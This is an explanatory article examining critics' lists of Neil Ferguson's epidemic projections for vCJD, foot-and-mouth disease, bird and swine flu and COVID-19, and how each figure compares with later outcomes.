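# Neil Ferguson's epidemic projections as a test of catastrophe models

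## Who Neil Ferguson is and what his critics say he got wrong

Neil Ferguson is a mathematical epidemiologist at Imperial College London. He builds computer models of how infections spread, which governments have used to judge how bad an epidemic might get and what would slow it. He has been a professor at Imperial since 2001 and has directed its centre for modelling infectious disease since he founded it in 2007. His *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2023), written for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, says he joined an emergency group of about fifteen scientists who advised the government on the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak in British livestock. He then served on its successor, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), for pandemic influenza in 2009, Ebola in 2014, Zika in 2016 and COVID-19 in 2020. He was unpaid apart from travel expenses. His foot-and-mouth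 work earned him an OBE in 2002, according to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Professor Neil Ferguson OBE FMedSci*. He gave up his advisory role in May 2020 after the Telegraph reported that he had broken distancing rules to meet a woman, as Hutton (2020) recounted in *This U.K. scientist helped shape the country's social distancing rules*. His team continued modelling for one of SAGE's subgroups.

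By then people were already arguing about his earlier work. On 16 March 2020 his team had published a report projecting that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die of COVID-19 if nobody did anything to slow it, and a week later the country went into lockdown. Opponents of the lockdown compared the highest numbers he had published or stated for earlier epidemics with the deaths that followed, and asked why the government had listened to him.

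### The list and its versions

The Spectator's pseudonymous gossip columnist, Steerpike, published an early and unusually full version of these criticisms in April 2020, in *Six questions that Neil Ferguson should be asked*. John Fund published a shorter one in the American magazine National Review (2020) the day after Ferguson resigned. On 10 May the science writer Matt Ridley and the Conservative MP David Davis published another in the Telegraph. They argued that financial forecasters, the Treasury and climate scientists also cite model output as if it were evidence. A graphic with much the same numbers spread on Facebook, and Scottish fact-checkers at The Ferret examined it in *Fact check* (2020).

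| Disease | Figure in the list | Outcome in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Mad cow disease in people | 136,000 deaths (Ridley and Davis); 150,000 (National Review) | 177 UK deaths |
| Bird flu | 150 million deaths (National Review); 200 million (Steerpike; Ridley and Davis) | 282 deaths worldwide, 2003 to 2009 |
| Swine flu | 65,000 UK deaths | 457 UK deaths |
| Foot-and-mouth disease | 150,000 human deaths (National Review before its correction; the Facebook graphic) | "fewer than 200" |
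| COVID-19 | 500,000 UK deaths (National Review; the Facebook graphic) | epidemic still under way |

The two mad cow figures come from two different papers. *A Note on a Media Version of Neil Ferguson's "Track Record"*, a blog post, traces the Telegraph's numbers to the newspaper's own live politics feed a few days earlier, and the 136,000 to a 2000 article in *Nature* that gave a range of 63 to 136,000 cases. The 150,000 is the top of a range that Ferguson's group published in 2002. For bird flu, Steerpike quoted a 2005 remark to the Guardian in which Ferguson scaled the deaths from the 1918 influenza up to the modern population and got "around 200 million people probably". National Review quoted nothing to support its figure of 150 million.

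Steerpike had given the 2002 mad cow estimate as between 50 and 50,000 deaths, rising to 150,000 if sheep had an epidemic too. National Review and the Telegraph kept only the top number when they repeated the list. Both kept the words "up to", so neither strictly wrote that Ferguson expected 150,000 deaths, but a reader who sees "up to 150,000" and then "only 177" will take it that way.

The foot-and-mouth row has no source. Foot-and-mouth is a disease of cattle, sheep and pigs that people very rarely catch. The Ferret looked for a forecast of 150,000 human deaths and found none, and noted that the 2001 outbreak had no reported human deaths and that Britain had not had a reported human case since 1966. The row probably comes from a mistake in Fund's post, which originally said, in a passage about foot-and-mouth, that Ferguson had predicted up to 150,000 people could die and that there were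 fewer than 200 deaths. Both numbers fit mad cow disease. National Review later moved the 150,000 to the correct disease and apologised in an editor's note, but the graphic was still circulating in November. The Spectator Australia's *Covid notes* (2020) made a similar mistake in reverse when it applied criticisms by Michael Thrusfield, a veterinary epidemiologist whom Steerpike had cited on foot-and-mouth, to mad cow disease.

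### The charge and the reply

The critics have a serious argument even without the foot-and-mouth dispute. Honest estimates of uncertain things should sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. The figures for the three older human diseases were all far too high, by about 140 times for swine flu and, using the Telegraph's figure, about 770 times for mad cow disease. One overestimate could be bad luck, but a run of them over two decades suggests a method, or an incentive, that leans towards alarm. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson of Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, quoted in The Spectator Australia, wrote of modellers with "a 20-year track record of getting things wrong".

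Governments also acted on this work, so if the models habitually overshoot, the harm goes beyond academic reputation and recurs each time. Steerpike puts the toll of foot-and-mouth at more than six million slaughtered animals and an estimated £10 billion. The Spectator Australia adds £1.2 billion spent on flu remedies in 2009. The lockdown was a later response to such projections.

Critics also see a motive for gloomy forecasts in one of Ferguson's remarks. In July 2021 he told the BBC it was "almost inevitable" that Britain would reach 100,000 COVID-19 cases a day, but it did not. He defended himself to Politico by saying, "I'm quite happy to be wrong if it's wrong in the right direction". UnHerd, an online magazine, asked why a forecast that is too gloomy should count as an error in the right direction. Ferguson may also have simply been expressing relief that fewer people had fallen ill.

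Ferguson's defenders answer that the list treats several different kinds of numbers as forecasts. The Ferret rated the graphic false on the ground that its figures were upper limits and worst cases. The economist's blog post on Econlib makes the same point about the figure of 2.2 million American COVID-19 deaths, which assumed no precautions and no vaccine. Upper limits are supposed to overshoot. If a modeller publishes sound 95% ranges, the outcome should exceed the top of the range only about one time in forty. A list of these upper limits will therefore show large errors, all in one direction, even when the modeller has done everything right.

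*A Note on a Media Version* objects that the authors chose epidemics familiar to British newspaper readers and left out Ferguson's work on Ebola and Zika. A set of projections chosen because they were too high cannot show that all his errors were overestimates.

This reply doesn't settle the criticism, because an upper limit can still be carelessly high and a worst case can be badly chosen. The Ferret's defence also doesn't really cover the bird flu remark, which was mental arithmetic for a journalist. Bob Ward of the London School of Economics offered a different defence, attributing the attacks to a media campaign by ideological opponents of the COVID-19 measures (Ward 2020). That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether the numbers were sound.

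In his blog post *So the real scandal is*, of 8 May 2020, Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, initially accepted Fund's list and asked why nobody had discussed such an atrocious record. One explanation he suggested was that a scientist's successes can be traced through citations and posts, while the mistakes stay more or less secret. That is a fair argument for compiling lists like Fund's. But Gelman also said he would need to see the exact quotations. After a reader sent him the 2002 abstract with its range of 50 to 50,000, he added a postscript conceding some truth to the view that Ferguson had not really made all those errors.

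Ferguson disputes how far governments followed him. In a statement of the same title for the inquiry's module on the pandemic itself, Ferguson (2023) wrote that he never had meetings or discussions with ministers, and Times Higher Education's *Neil Ferguson* (2020) reports that he rejected a "false narrative" that he was responsible for lockdowns. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reported that Heneghan and Jefferson were still attacking the inquiry in February 2026, this time over its finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved 23,000 lives, a number that came from modelling by Ferguson's team.

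### R0 and the infection fatality ratio

The *basic reproduction number*, R0, is the average number of people, animals or farms that one case infects when all the others are susceptible. For a human disease, it depends on how often people meet, how long they stay infectious and how likely the infection is to pass at each contact. An epidemic grows when R0 is above 1. To stop the growth, control measures or immunity must block a share 1 − 1/R0 of transmission, which Ferguson gives as half for an R0 of 2 and three quarters for an R0 of 4.

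If nothing blocks transmission, the epidemic continues until too few people are left to infect. In the simplest textbook model, the share z of the population that ever catches the disease satisfies z = 1 − e^(−R0·z), which gives about 80% for an R0 of 2. This is well above the 50% at which the epidemic stops growing, because people who are infectious at that point go on infecting others for a while.

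The *infection fatality ratio* is the share of infected people who die of the infection, while the case fatality ratio counts deaths only among confirmed cases. Early in 2020 China was testing mainly people with pneumonia or other severe illness, so Ferguson (2023) argues in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* that its case fatality ratios were a poor guide to what the virus would do to a whole population. The infection fatality ratio can also be used to estimate infections from deaths. If it is 1%, there were about 100 infections for each death at the time when the person who died fell ill. In March 2020 Ferguson and his colleague John Edmunds used this to guess how many British cases the tests were missing. They allowed two weeks from symptoms to death and tenfold growth in infections over that time, which makes roughly 1,000 infections for every death.

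On an imaginary island of one million people, a disease with an R0 of 2 and an infection fatality ratio of 1% would infect about 800,000 people and kill 8,000. Doubling the fatality ratio would double the deaths, but raising R0 from 2 to 3 would increase the share infected only from 80% to 94%. For a new disease, an error in the fatality ratio will therefore usually distort this kind of estimate more than an error in R0.

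### Kinds of figure and how each could be wrong

A *forecast* is a statement of what is expected to happen. "The island's hospitals will admit between 80 and 120 patients next week" is a forecast, and it would be wrong if they admitted 300. If the forecaster attaches probabilities, one miss is weak evidence against the forecaster, and the proper test is calibration, which means that over many forecasts, events given a 90% chance should happen about nine times in ten. Ferguson thinks epidemic forecasts are worth making only a few weeks ahead, because behaviour and policy change. His prediction of 100,000 cases a day was a forecast in this sense, and it was wrong. He now calls the statement "ill-advised".

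A *scenario projection* is a model's estimate of what will happen if stated conditions hold, with no claim that they will. For example, a model might project that if an island shuts its schools on Monday and changes nothing else, 3,000 people will be ill by June. Ferguson uses "What will" to describe a forecast and "What if" to describe a scenario. If the island shuts its schools and does nothing else, the June count is a fair test of the projection. If it also closes the bars, the count can neither refute nor confirm the projection, and critics have to look for faults in the model's inputs, structure or computer code.

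In a *no-control scenario*, neither government nor public does anything to slow the disease. For example, "If every islander carries on as normal, 8,000 will die." People who see their neighbours dying change their behaviour, so this condition almost never holds, and a lower death toll is no evidence against the figure. The inputs can still be checked. Antibody surveys show how many people have caught the disease, which makes it possible to determine the infection fatality ratio, and early growth in cases gives a rough estimate of R0. The condition attached to a figure determines what kind of figure it is, whatever verb the modellers chose. A commenter on Gelman's blog pointed out that the March 2020 report itself says "we would predict" about its 510,000 deaths, in a passage that calls the absence of any control measures or change in behaviour unlikely.

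An *upper confidence limit* is the top of the range of values that are compatible with the data under a statistical model. The statement "Deaths so far are consistent with a final toll of anything from 20 to 9,000" has an upper limit of 9,000, but it doesn't mean that 9,000 is likely. A toll of 30 is inside the range. A toll of 5 or 12,000 would count against the estimate, and so would proof that the model had assumed something false, such as the wrong incubation period. Critics may also fairly complain that a range this wide is of little use, which is different from saying it was wrong.

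A *reasonable worst case* is a severe but plausible outcome that a government chooses to plan against. For example, an island might prepare for 5,000 deaths even though its doctors expect far fewer. A mild epidemic does not discredit the worst case, just as a year without a fire does not discredit fire insurance. The worst case was too low if the outcome is worse, and too high if evidence available at the time had already ruled out anything so bad. It is hard to show that it was too high when the government gave it no probability, and Ferguson admits that the definition of "reasonable" has always been subjective. He also thinks the label can make people complacent. In March 2020 SAGE adopted Imperial's estimates of the infection fatality ratio as its reasonable worst case for COVID-19. Officials regard a worst case as unlikely almost by definition, so Ferguson suspects that this contributed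 to the government's slow start.

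## Mad cow disease and foot-and-mouth, 2000 to 2003

The mad cow figures on the critics' lists come from work by Ferguson with Roy Anderson, Azra Ghani and other colleagues, first at Oxford and then at Imperial. Mad cow disease, or bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), appeared in Britain in 1986. In 1996 the government announced that BSE might cause variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), a new and always fatal brain disease that mostly struck people in their twenties and thirties. The group estimated that about 750,000 infected cattle had entered the British food supply by then. A handful of people had died of vCJD, and nobody knew whether the final death toll would be small or very large.

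### Why early deaths could not fix the total

The group used *back-calculation*, a method that epidemiologists had developed for AIDS, another disease with a long and variable delay between infection and illness. Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues (2002), in *The transmission dynamics of BSE and vCJD*, give the basic equation:

c(u) = ∫₀ᵘ f(u − t) · I(t) dt

Here c(u) is the number of cases appearing at time u, I(t) is the number of infections at an earlier time t, and f(u − t) is the probability that the incubation period lasts u − t. Any one of these can be worked out from the other two. For cattle, the group had good records of cases and a fair idea of the incubation period, so they could estimate infections. For people, they had only the deaths. They could use the cattle model to estimate roughly when people had eaten infected beef, but not how easily beef infected people or how long the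 disease then took to appear.

Suppose 100 people have died so far. If half of the incubation periods have ended, 200 people will die in all. If only 0.2% have ended, the 100 are the fastest cases and the total will be 50,000. A slow rise in deaths is consistent with both totals. Ghani and colleagues concluded that researchers could not determine the incubation period from case numbers alone until the epidemic had clearly peaked.

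The group could rule out some totals. For each possible total, they looked for any combination of the unknowns that would reproduce the deaths so far, by year and by age. The published range contains every total that fitted about as well as the best one.

### From 136,000 to 40

The group's first analysis, which used deaths to the end of 1997, gave a range from a very small number of cases to more than a million. In August 2000 the group narrowed this to between 63 and 136,000. According to the journal's press release, carried by the genetics site HUM-MOLGEN as *A Modelling Study on Variant Creutzfeld-Jacob Disease Mortality* (2000), there would be more than 6,000 cases only if the average incubation period was about as long as a human life. Newspapers treated the new paper as good news, although twenty years later it appeared on a list of Ferguson's scares. In *Scientists scale back predictions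 of CJD epidemic*, Connor (2000) wrote in the Independent that a large epidemic was now out of the question, and quoted Ghani as saying that the group had ruled out "an epidemic of many millions".

The government was more pessimistic that autumn. In *British government warns variant CJD deaths may rise to 250,000*, Hyland (2000) reported for the World Socialist Web Site that the new official worst case was 250,000 deaths. Deaths had nearly doubled, from 15 in 1999 to 28 in 2000.

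They then began to fall, and the ranges narrowed. The outcomes in this table come from the national surveillance unit's count, NCJDRSU's *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK (By Calendar Year)* (2025), which lists 178 deaths in all, 121 of them by the end of 2002.

| Published | Uses deaths up to | Estimate | Deaths that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2000 | end of 1999 | 63 to 136,000 cases in total | 178 in total |
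| January 2002 | end of 2000 | 50 to 50,000 future deaths, from beef alone | 94 |
| April 2003 | end of 2001 | 10 to 7,000 future deaths | 74 |
| April 2003 | end of 2002 | 40 future deaths (range 9 to 540) | 57 |

The last row comes from *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK*, by Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues. They attribute the fall in the upper limit, from 50,000 to 540 in little more than a year, entirely to two more years of declining deaths and the steady age pattern of the victims. Once the peak had passed, they could also estimate the average incubation period, at 12.6 years. All four estimates cover only the 40% of the population with a particular version of the prion protein gene, because every patient tested by then had that version.

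The 150,000 figure comes from *Estimating the human health risk from possible BSE infection*, a January 2002 paper by Ferguson, Ghani and colleagues. It was mainly about sheep, which had eaten some of the same contaminated feed as cattle. Laboratories had found no BSE in the brains of 180 sheep, but that was far too few to rule it out. The group therefore asked what would happen if sheep had caught it, and wrote that they were not estimating how likely this was.

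For beef alone, Ferguson and his colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval of 50 to 50,000 future deaths. The upper limit rose to 150,000 only when they also assumed that BSE was spreading from flock to flock in a growing epidemic and that an infected sheep was ten times as infectious to people as an infected cow. With only one of those assumptions, the upper limit was 70,000 or less. Both 50,000 and 150,000 were therefore upper confidence limits rather than forecasts, and the larger figure also depended on a pessimistic scenario.

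The same paper has a figure closer to a forecast, which the critics' lists leave out. The best-fitting versions of the model generally gave between 100 and 1,000 future deaths. The actual number so far is 94, just under that range. The group cautioned that the fit varied little for any total below 10,000, so they had only slight grounds for favoring 500 deaths over 5,000.

### How much credit the vCJD estimates deserve

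All four ranges contained the outcome, but it is hard to be wrong with a range as wide as 50 to 50,000. Anderson came close to conceding this thirteen years after the 2000 paper, when he told Prospect, "I think in a normal world we wouldn't have published." He added that it was not a normal world and that some people had feared millions of deaths.

The group's short-term ranges were narrower and make a better test. In the 2002 paper they projected 20 to 100 deaths for 2001 and 2002 together, and 37 people died. For 2001 to 2005 they projected 40 to 400, and 69 died. For the decade to 2010 they projected 40 to 1,200, and 87 died. All three totals fell within the ranges, but in the lower part of each.

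The group arguably should also have known enough to set lower limits. Doctors already had evidence that another form of CJD, caught through contaminated growth hormone, had an average incubation period of nine or ten years. The 2000 estimate reached 136,000 only by allowing averages longer than 60 years. The group argued that an injection of human tissue is a poor guide to what happens when people eat cattle. That was reasonable, but it meant giving almost no weight to the best available comparison, which turned out to be fairly good. Roberts, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK*, put the average for vCJD at about 12 years.

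The group's statistics were also less settled than the ranges suggest, because a 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within one version of a model, and the results changed between versions. In 2000 the group had projected more than 6,000 cases only if the incubation period was lifelong. In 2002, after changing its methods, it capped the average incubation period at 60 years and still got an upper limit of 35,000. Other assumptions about who had eaten what, and when, raised the upper limit for beef to as much as 100,000.

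In 2001 researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, also using back-calculation, had already produced a lower estimate of a few thousand deaths at most, at perhaps 100 a year. According to Infection Control Today's *New Study `Optimistically' Estimates vCJD Death Toll*, the group with the 136,000 figure quickly called this too optimistic. Ferguson and colleagues argued in 2002 that the lower estimates relied on cruder assumptions about how much infected beef people had eaten. The lower estimates were closer to the outcome but still too high, because deaths never passed 28 in a year. BBC News, covering the dispute, described Imperial's "as many as 100,000" as the best guess until then of the death toll, treating an upper limit as a central estimate almost twenty years before the critics did.

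The group's central estimates were not always too high. In 2003 Ghani and colleagues expected 20 deaths in 2003 to 2005, and there were 32. They expected 40 from 2003 onwards, and there have been 57. When they included a survey in which one of 8,318 removed appendixes had tested positive for the abnormal protein, the second estimate rose from 40 to 100, with a range of 10 to 2,600, which put the central estimate above the 57 deaths recorded.

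A later projection from Imperial, of which Ferguson was not an author, is probably the clearest overestimate in this line of work. *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic* (Garske and Ghani, 2010) allowed for silent carriers, blood transfusions and long incubation in people with other versions of the gene. Roberts and colleagues give its forecast as 390 further cases, with a range of 84 to 3,000. Ten people have died since the end of 2009, none after 2016, and Roberts and colleagues now put the chance of no more cases at 48%.

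### The foot-and-mouth models and the cull

Foot-and-mouth disease spreads within days, so in 2001 the modellers could see within weeks how accurate their predictions were. Several groups advised the government during the outbreak, and all treated the farm, rather than the animal, as the unit of infection. *The foot-and-mouth epidemic in Great Britain* (2001) describes the model Ferguson's team used. The model accounted for changes in contact between farms after the government restricted livestock movements.

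Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009), in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, describe a similar model, which they adapted from one that another team had built during the epidemic. Its central rule is roughly this:

rate at which farm i infects farm j = infectiousness of i × susceptibility of j × K(distance between them)

Farms with more animals are more infectious and more susceptible, and cattle farms are at higher risk than sheep farms. K falls with distance at a rate the modellers estimated from traced infections. The simulation infects farms at random according to these rates, removes the farms a given policy would cull, and is run many times.

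Speed of slaughter matters a great deal in a model like this, because a farm stops infecting others once its animals are dead. Killing the animals on neighbouring farms can remove infections that do not yet show, and it leaves fewer animals nearby for the virus to infect. The government aimed to slaughter animals on infected farms within 24 hours of a report and those on neighbouring farms within 48 hours. The cull on neighbouring farms, known as the *contiguous cull*, applied whether or not the animals showed any sign of disease. It officially began on 27 March 2001, and from 26 April the government exempted some cattle and rare breeds.

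By the end of September there had been 2,026 infected farms. *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic* notes that officials declared many of these on clinical signs alone, so the true number is uncertain. Officials also culled animals on 250 suspected farms and, as a precaution, on 8,570 others. About 5,300 of those 8,570 farms neighboured an infected farm or had other known links to one. Most of the rest were part of a separate cull of sheep within three kilometres of infected farms in Cumbria and south-west Scotland.

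Estimates of the number of animals killed vary more. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* gives over two million, while Steerpike gives more than six million. One reason is that Steerpike's total includes about 2.3 million animals killed in separate welfare culls, which did not target farms with a raised risk of infection. Without them, roughly four million were killed to control the disease, so the lower figure must leave out many of these too. Counts that rely on farm census records can also miss animals born since the census.

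### What the modellers predicted in 2001

Reports on the farming news site FWi let readers tell the groups apart. The first three predictions below are from Driver (2001), *Foot-and-mouth toll could top 4000*, written when there had been 486 cases.

| Date | Source | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Veterinary Laboratory Agency | 4,411 cases by the end of June under current controls | fewer than 1,947 |
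| 23 March | University of Edinburgh | more than 918 cases | passed by 4 April |
| 23 March | Imperial College | 70 new cases a day for at least a fortnight | about 44 a day up to 4 April |
| 4 April | Imperial College | below 10 a day by 14 June, with slaughter in 24 and 48 hours | about 7 a day on average, 4 April to 12 August |
| 13 August | new model, reported with Ferguson's warning | total could double to nearly 4,000 | 79 more cases, 2,026 in all |

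The government's veterinary agency, not Ferguson, produced the figure of more than 4,000 that the government's chief scientist, David King, repeated in public. Imperial's forecast for late March was too high by more than half. In FWi's *Disease has peaked, say scientists* (2001), King attributed the difference to faster slaughter and the cull on adjacent farms, which he said had already brought cases down from a projected 65 to 70 a day to between 40 and 45.

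Imperial's April prediction of a steep decline was broadly right, and was the only optimistic one among the group's foot-and-mouth predictions covered here. It was conditional on slaughter within 24 and 48 hours, but Tildesley and colleagues found that officials rarely met those targets. The decline came anyway, so the prediction's success is little help in judging whether the targets were what mattered.

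Ferguson's warning in August was a scenario. He told the Daily Telegraph to expect "a significant resurgence" if the country relaxed farm hygiene, limits on livestock movements or culling. FWi's *Virus set for winter comeback* (2001) put the doubling of cases in its opening line and the condition lower down. The resurgence never came, but that would count against him only if the controls had been relaxed.

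### Was the contiguous cull needed?

The more serious dispute is over the cull on neighbouring farms. Two groups of veterinary specialists, Kitching and colleagues in 2006 and Mansley and colleagues in 2011, argue that spread was already under control a week before this contiguous cull began. Their case depends on the delay between infection and diagnosis. Animals take several days to show signs, so most farms reported at the start of April had been infected in March. This is hard to reconcile with King's account of the falling numbers. By 4 April the contiguous cull had been running for only eight days, which is very little time to prevent a third of the expected cases. Faster slaughter on infected farms may explain some of the gap, but Imperial's March forecast may also have been too high because the epidemic was already starting to decline.

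Ferguson's team concluded the opposite. In October 2001, Ferguson, Donnelly and Anderson wrote in *Transmission intensity and impact of control policies* that extended culling had been "essential for controlling the epidemic to the extent achieved", and that using the most efficient measures earlier and more strictly would have made the epidemic substantially smaller.

Tildesley and colleagues tested whether the contiguous cull helped by simulating the epidemic without it and leaving the other culls unchanged. On average, 13,145 farms lost their animals in the simulations, compared with 10,598 in reality (not counting the suspected farms), and the epidemic lasted 346 days instead of 220. This supports the cull, but not decisively, because the simulated totals ranged from 9,499 to 16,188 farms and the real total is well within that range. The result for duration is stronger, since the real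 epidemic was slightly shorter than the simulated range of 229 to 529 days.

Both sides may also be right, because an epidemic can be past its peak and still have months to run. Ordinary measures could have brought it past its peak, as the vets argue, and the cull could still have shortened it, as the modellers argue. Whether a shorter epidemic justified slaughter on thousands of healthy farms depends as much on how the losses are weighed as on epidemiology. Tildesley and colleagues cite estimates that as few as several percent of the farms culled as a precaution had any infection. They also found that officials had tended to pick low-risk sheep farms over higher-risk cattle farms, which they think led to the loss of an extra 1,000 to 2,000 farms.

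Both papers that support the cull rely on farm-to-farm models fitted to the 2001 epidemic, in which the cull took place. Nobody observed the epidemic without it, and more simulations of the same kind can't make up for that. Tildesley and colleagues use a transmission rule with no term for farmers becoming more careful as the disease came closer. If that care helped slow the virus, the model may overestimate the effect of culling, and therefore the size of the epidemic without it. Because the two papers use similar methods, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. The vets' argument from timing avoids this problem, but it cannot establish how long the epidemic would have lasted without the cull.

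Even the modellers' support for the policy has limits. Tildesley and colleagues found that contiguous culling slightly increased the number of farms lost in areas with few livestock, such as Surrey and Norfolk. They also concluded that if a future government vaccinated animals around an outbreak, culling on neighbouring farms as well would tend to increase losses, because vaccination would already protect many of those farms.

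## Influenza and COVID-19, 2005 to 2026

### Bird flu and swine flu

Ferguson made his remark about 200 million deaths in August 2005, when the H5N1 strain of bird flu was killing poultry across Asia and more than half of the few people known to have caught it. He assumed that a flu pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918 would follow. The Ferret quotes him as saying that about 40 million people died in 1918 and that there were "six times more people on the planet now". That multiplier was too high. The world had about 1.8 billion people in 1918 and 6.5 billion in 2005, so the estimate should have been about 145 million. National Review's figure of 150 million may have come from David Nabarro, the United Nations influenza coordinator. The Mail & Guardian reported that he had given it as a possible toll, and that the World Health Organization thought 2 million to 7.4 million more likely.

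No H5N1 pandemic has occurred. WHO (2026) counts 479 deaths among 1,002 known human cases from 2003 to 7 August 2026. WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) reports the first death linked to infected dairy cattle, that of a farm worker in Washington State, and no evidence of spread between people. In 2025, Imperial's Thomas Rawson and colleagues simulated the virus's spread through 35,974 American dairy herds and estimated that existing controls had prevented only about 175 reported outbreaks.

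The figure of 65,000 swine flu deaths was a reasonable worst case that the government published on 16 July 2009. The recorded toll was 457. Ferguson says the Health Protection Agency led the modelling that year, while Imperial and two other universities gave second opinions. In *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, her official review of the response, Hine (2010) found that the chief medical officer took great care to explain that the 65,000 figure was not a prediction, but that many people took it for one. She also found that the modelling became very accurate once better data arrived, although the government never used those later forecasts in public.

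The worst case may have been too high even on the evidence of the time. Ferguson recalls that when ministers had to decide on vaccine orders, the upper bound on the infection fatality ratio was about 0.1%. At that rate, 65,000 deaths would require more infections than the UK had people. (The final estimate was about 0.01%.) Delay was part of the problem. In Parallel Parliament's *Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate* (2011), the MP Gavin Barwell quotes Ferguson as saying that the government took three to four weeks to approve new worst cases. Barwell also quotes the chief medical officer, who had roughly calculated that there would be no more than a thousand deaths but felt unable to dissent from the agreed figure.

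The UK Parliament's science committee called worst-case scenarios "potentially misleading" and asked the government to emphasise the most probable outcomes, according to Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011). The committee's chair, Andrew Miller, still thought that no minister could have withheld the figure of 65,000 deaths.

### Rebuilding the 510,000 deaths

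The COVID-19 figure came from a simulation that Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues adapted from their model of pandemic influenza. They described it on 16 March 2020 in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, commonly called Report 9. The simulation assigns each person a household and, where appropriate, a school or workplace, and spreads the virus within those places and in the wider community.

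Three numbers are enough for a rough check of the published death total. Great Britain had about 65 million people. With an R0 of 2.4, 81% of them, or about 53 million, were infected in the simulation. An infection fatality ratio of 0.9% then gives about 474,000 deaths. The published total is 8% higher, and a ratio of 0.97% would close the gap, so the difference probably comes from rounding and from the ages of the people infected. The 81% is lower than the 88% that the textbook formula gives for the same R0 because people in the simulation keep meeting the same relatives and classmates, many of whom have already had the disease.

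The single figure for deaths greatly understates the uncertainty. Ferguson and colleagues gave a 95% range of 0.4% to 1.4% for the fatality ratio but no matching range for deaths. Multiplying the fatality range by their projected number of infections gives roughly 210,000 to 740,000 deaths. Varying R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 moved their total only from 410,000 to 550,000.

Later evidence supports the fatality ratio. In 2021, Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial estimated that it was 1.0% early in the first wave, using a different model fitted to English hospital, death and antibody data. The R0 was probably too low, since most later estimates for Britain are around 3 or higher. The projection of 510,000 deaths if people carried on as normal was therefore, if anything, an underestimate. It also left out the extra deaths that would have occurred once hospitals were overwhelmed.

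### Which scenario Britain resembled

Report 9 also projected deaths under two kinds of policy. *Mitigation* slows an epidemic without stopping its growth, while *suppression* reduces the number of people each case infects to below 1 and keeps it there. In the suppression runs, distancing began whenever weekly COVID-19 cases in intensive care passed a trigger of between 60 and 400, depending on the run, and ended once they had fallen far enough.

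| Scenario | Conditions | Deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| No control | nobody changes behaviour | 510,000 |
| Best mitigation | isolation of cases, household quarantine, distancing for over-70s | about 250,000 |
| Suppression, schools open | isolation, quarantine, distancing for everyone | 44,000 to 120,000 over two years |
| Suppression, schools closed | isolation, distancing for everyone, with or without quarantine | 5,600 to 71,000 over two years |
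| Recorded, whole UK | COVID-19 on the death certificate, to March 2022 | roughly 190,000 |

Britain's policy was closest to suppression, with lockdowns that ministers eased and reimposed, but its death toll was nearer to the mitigation figure. Without vaccines, which the model did not include, the toll would have exceeded the suppression totals by even more. Ferguson and colleagues had expected a vaccine to take 12 to 18 months or more, but the first British patients received one after nine months.

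New variants only partly explain the gap. About 70,000 people had died by the end of November 2020, before the more infectious Alpha variant took over. With its central R0 of 2.4, Report 9 had projected 8,700 to 53,000 deaths over two years if schools closed each time restrictions were triggered, and 85,000 to 98,000 if they stayed open. Britain closed schools during some restrictions and kept them open during others, and deaths were on course to exceed even the higher range.

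Some of the excess over the suppression totals came from policy. Ferguson and colleagues had written that Britain needed to act before intensive care admissions passed 200 a week. The government followed no such rule, and in autumn 2020 it waited until November to lock England down again, although SAGE had put a short lockdown at the top of its list of options in September. The suppression totals assumed that the rule would be followed, so this part of the excess doesn't count against them.

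The model itself also made the suppression totals too low. Its R0 was too low, which made suppression look easier than it was. Its published description also includes no care homes, where the virus was especially deadly. Imperial College London's *COVID-19 in England* attributes 23.3% of England's laboratory-confirmed deaths in the first wave to care homes, and puts the fatality ratio among elderly residents at 35.9%. Critics leave out the suppression totals because they list only numbers that were too high.

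Ferguson and colleagues correctly predicted the second wave. They wrote that infections would rebound soon after restrictions eased, and that without a vaccine, more successful initial suppression would lead to a larger later epidemic.

In June 2020 another Imperial team estimated that lockdown and other measures had already prevented 470,000 deaths in the UK, as Pulse's *Lockdown stopped 470k Covid-19 deaths in UK, say researchers* reported. This estimate doesn't independently support the projection of 510,000 deaths, because it too comes from comparing the real epidemic with a hypothetical one in which people carry on as normal.

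### Tests of the model

When Imperial released its code in spring 2020, programmers complained that it was messy and that two runs with the same settings could give different results. Some variation is deliberate, because the simulation infects people at random. The more serious worry was that the published tables might not match the program's output. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provided files for rebuilding those tables. The files earned a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme in which an outsider reruns the code behind a paper. The checker, Stephen Eglen of Cambridge, found only small differences. This shows that the group reported its results accurately, but showing that the model describes a real epidemic would require much more evidence.

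In the BMJ in October 2020, Ken Rice and colleagues at Edinburgh reported that they had rerun Ferguson's model with the original settings, reproduced the main results and compared them with the deaths that had followed. They found that the model would have forecast the first wave well if it had started with an R0 of about 3.5. This is evidence that the structure of the model was adequate and that an important input was wrong. It doesn't show that anyone could have made the forecast in March, because the researchers chose that value after seeing the data.

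Rice and colleagues also pointed out an odd result in Report 9. Adding school closures to the best mitigation package reduced peak demand for hospital beds but increased total deaths. In the original tables, the package cuts deaths by about 49% without school closures and by about 30% with them, a difference of roughly 100,000 lives. Closing schools for three months leaves more people uninfected, and when everything reopens they catch the virus in a second wave that also reaches the old. Rice and colleagues found that without a vaccine, no mitigation strategy would have kept deaths below 200,000.

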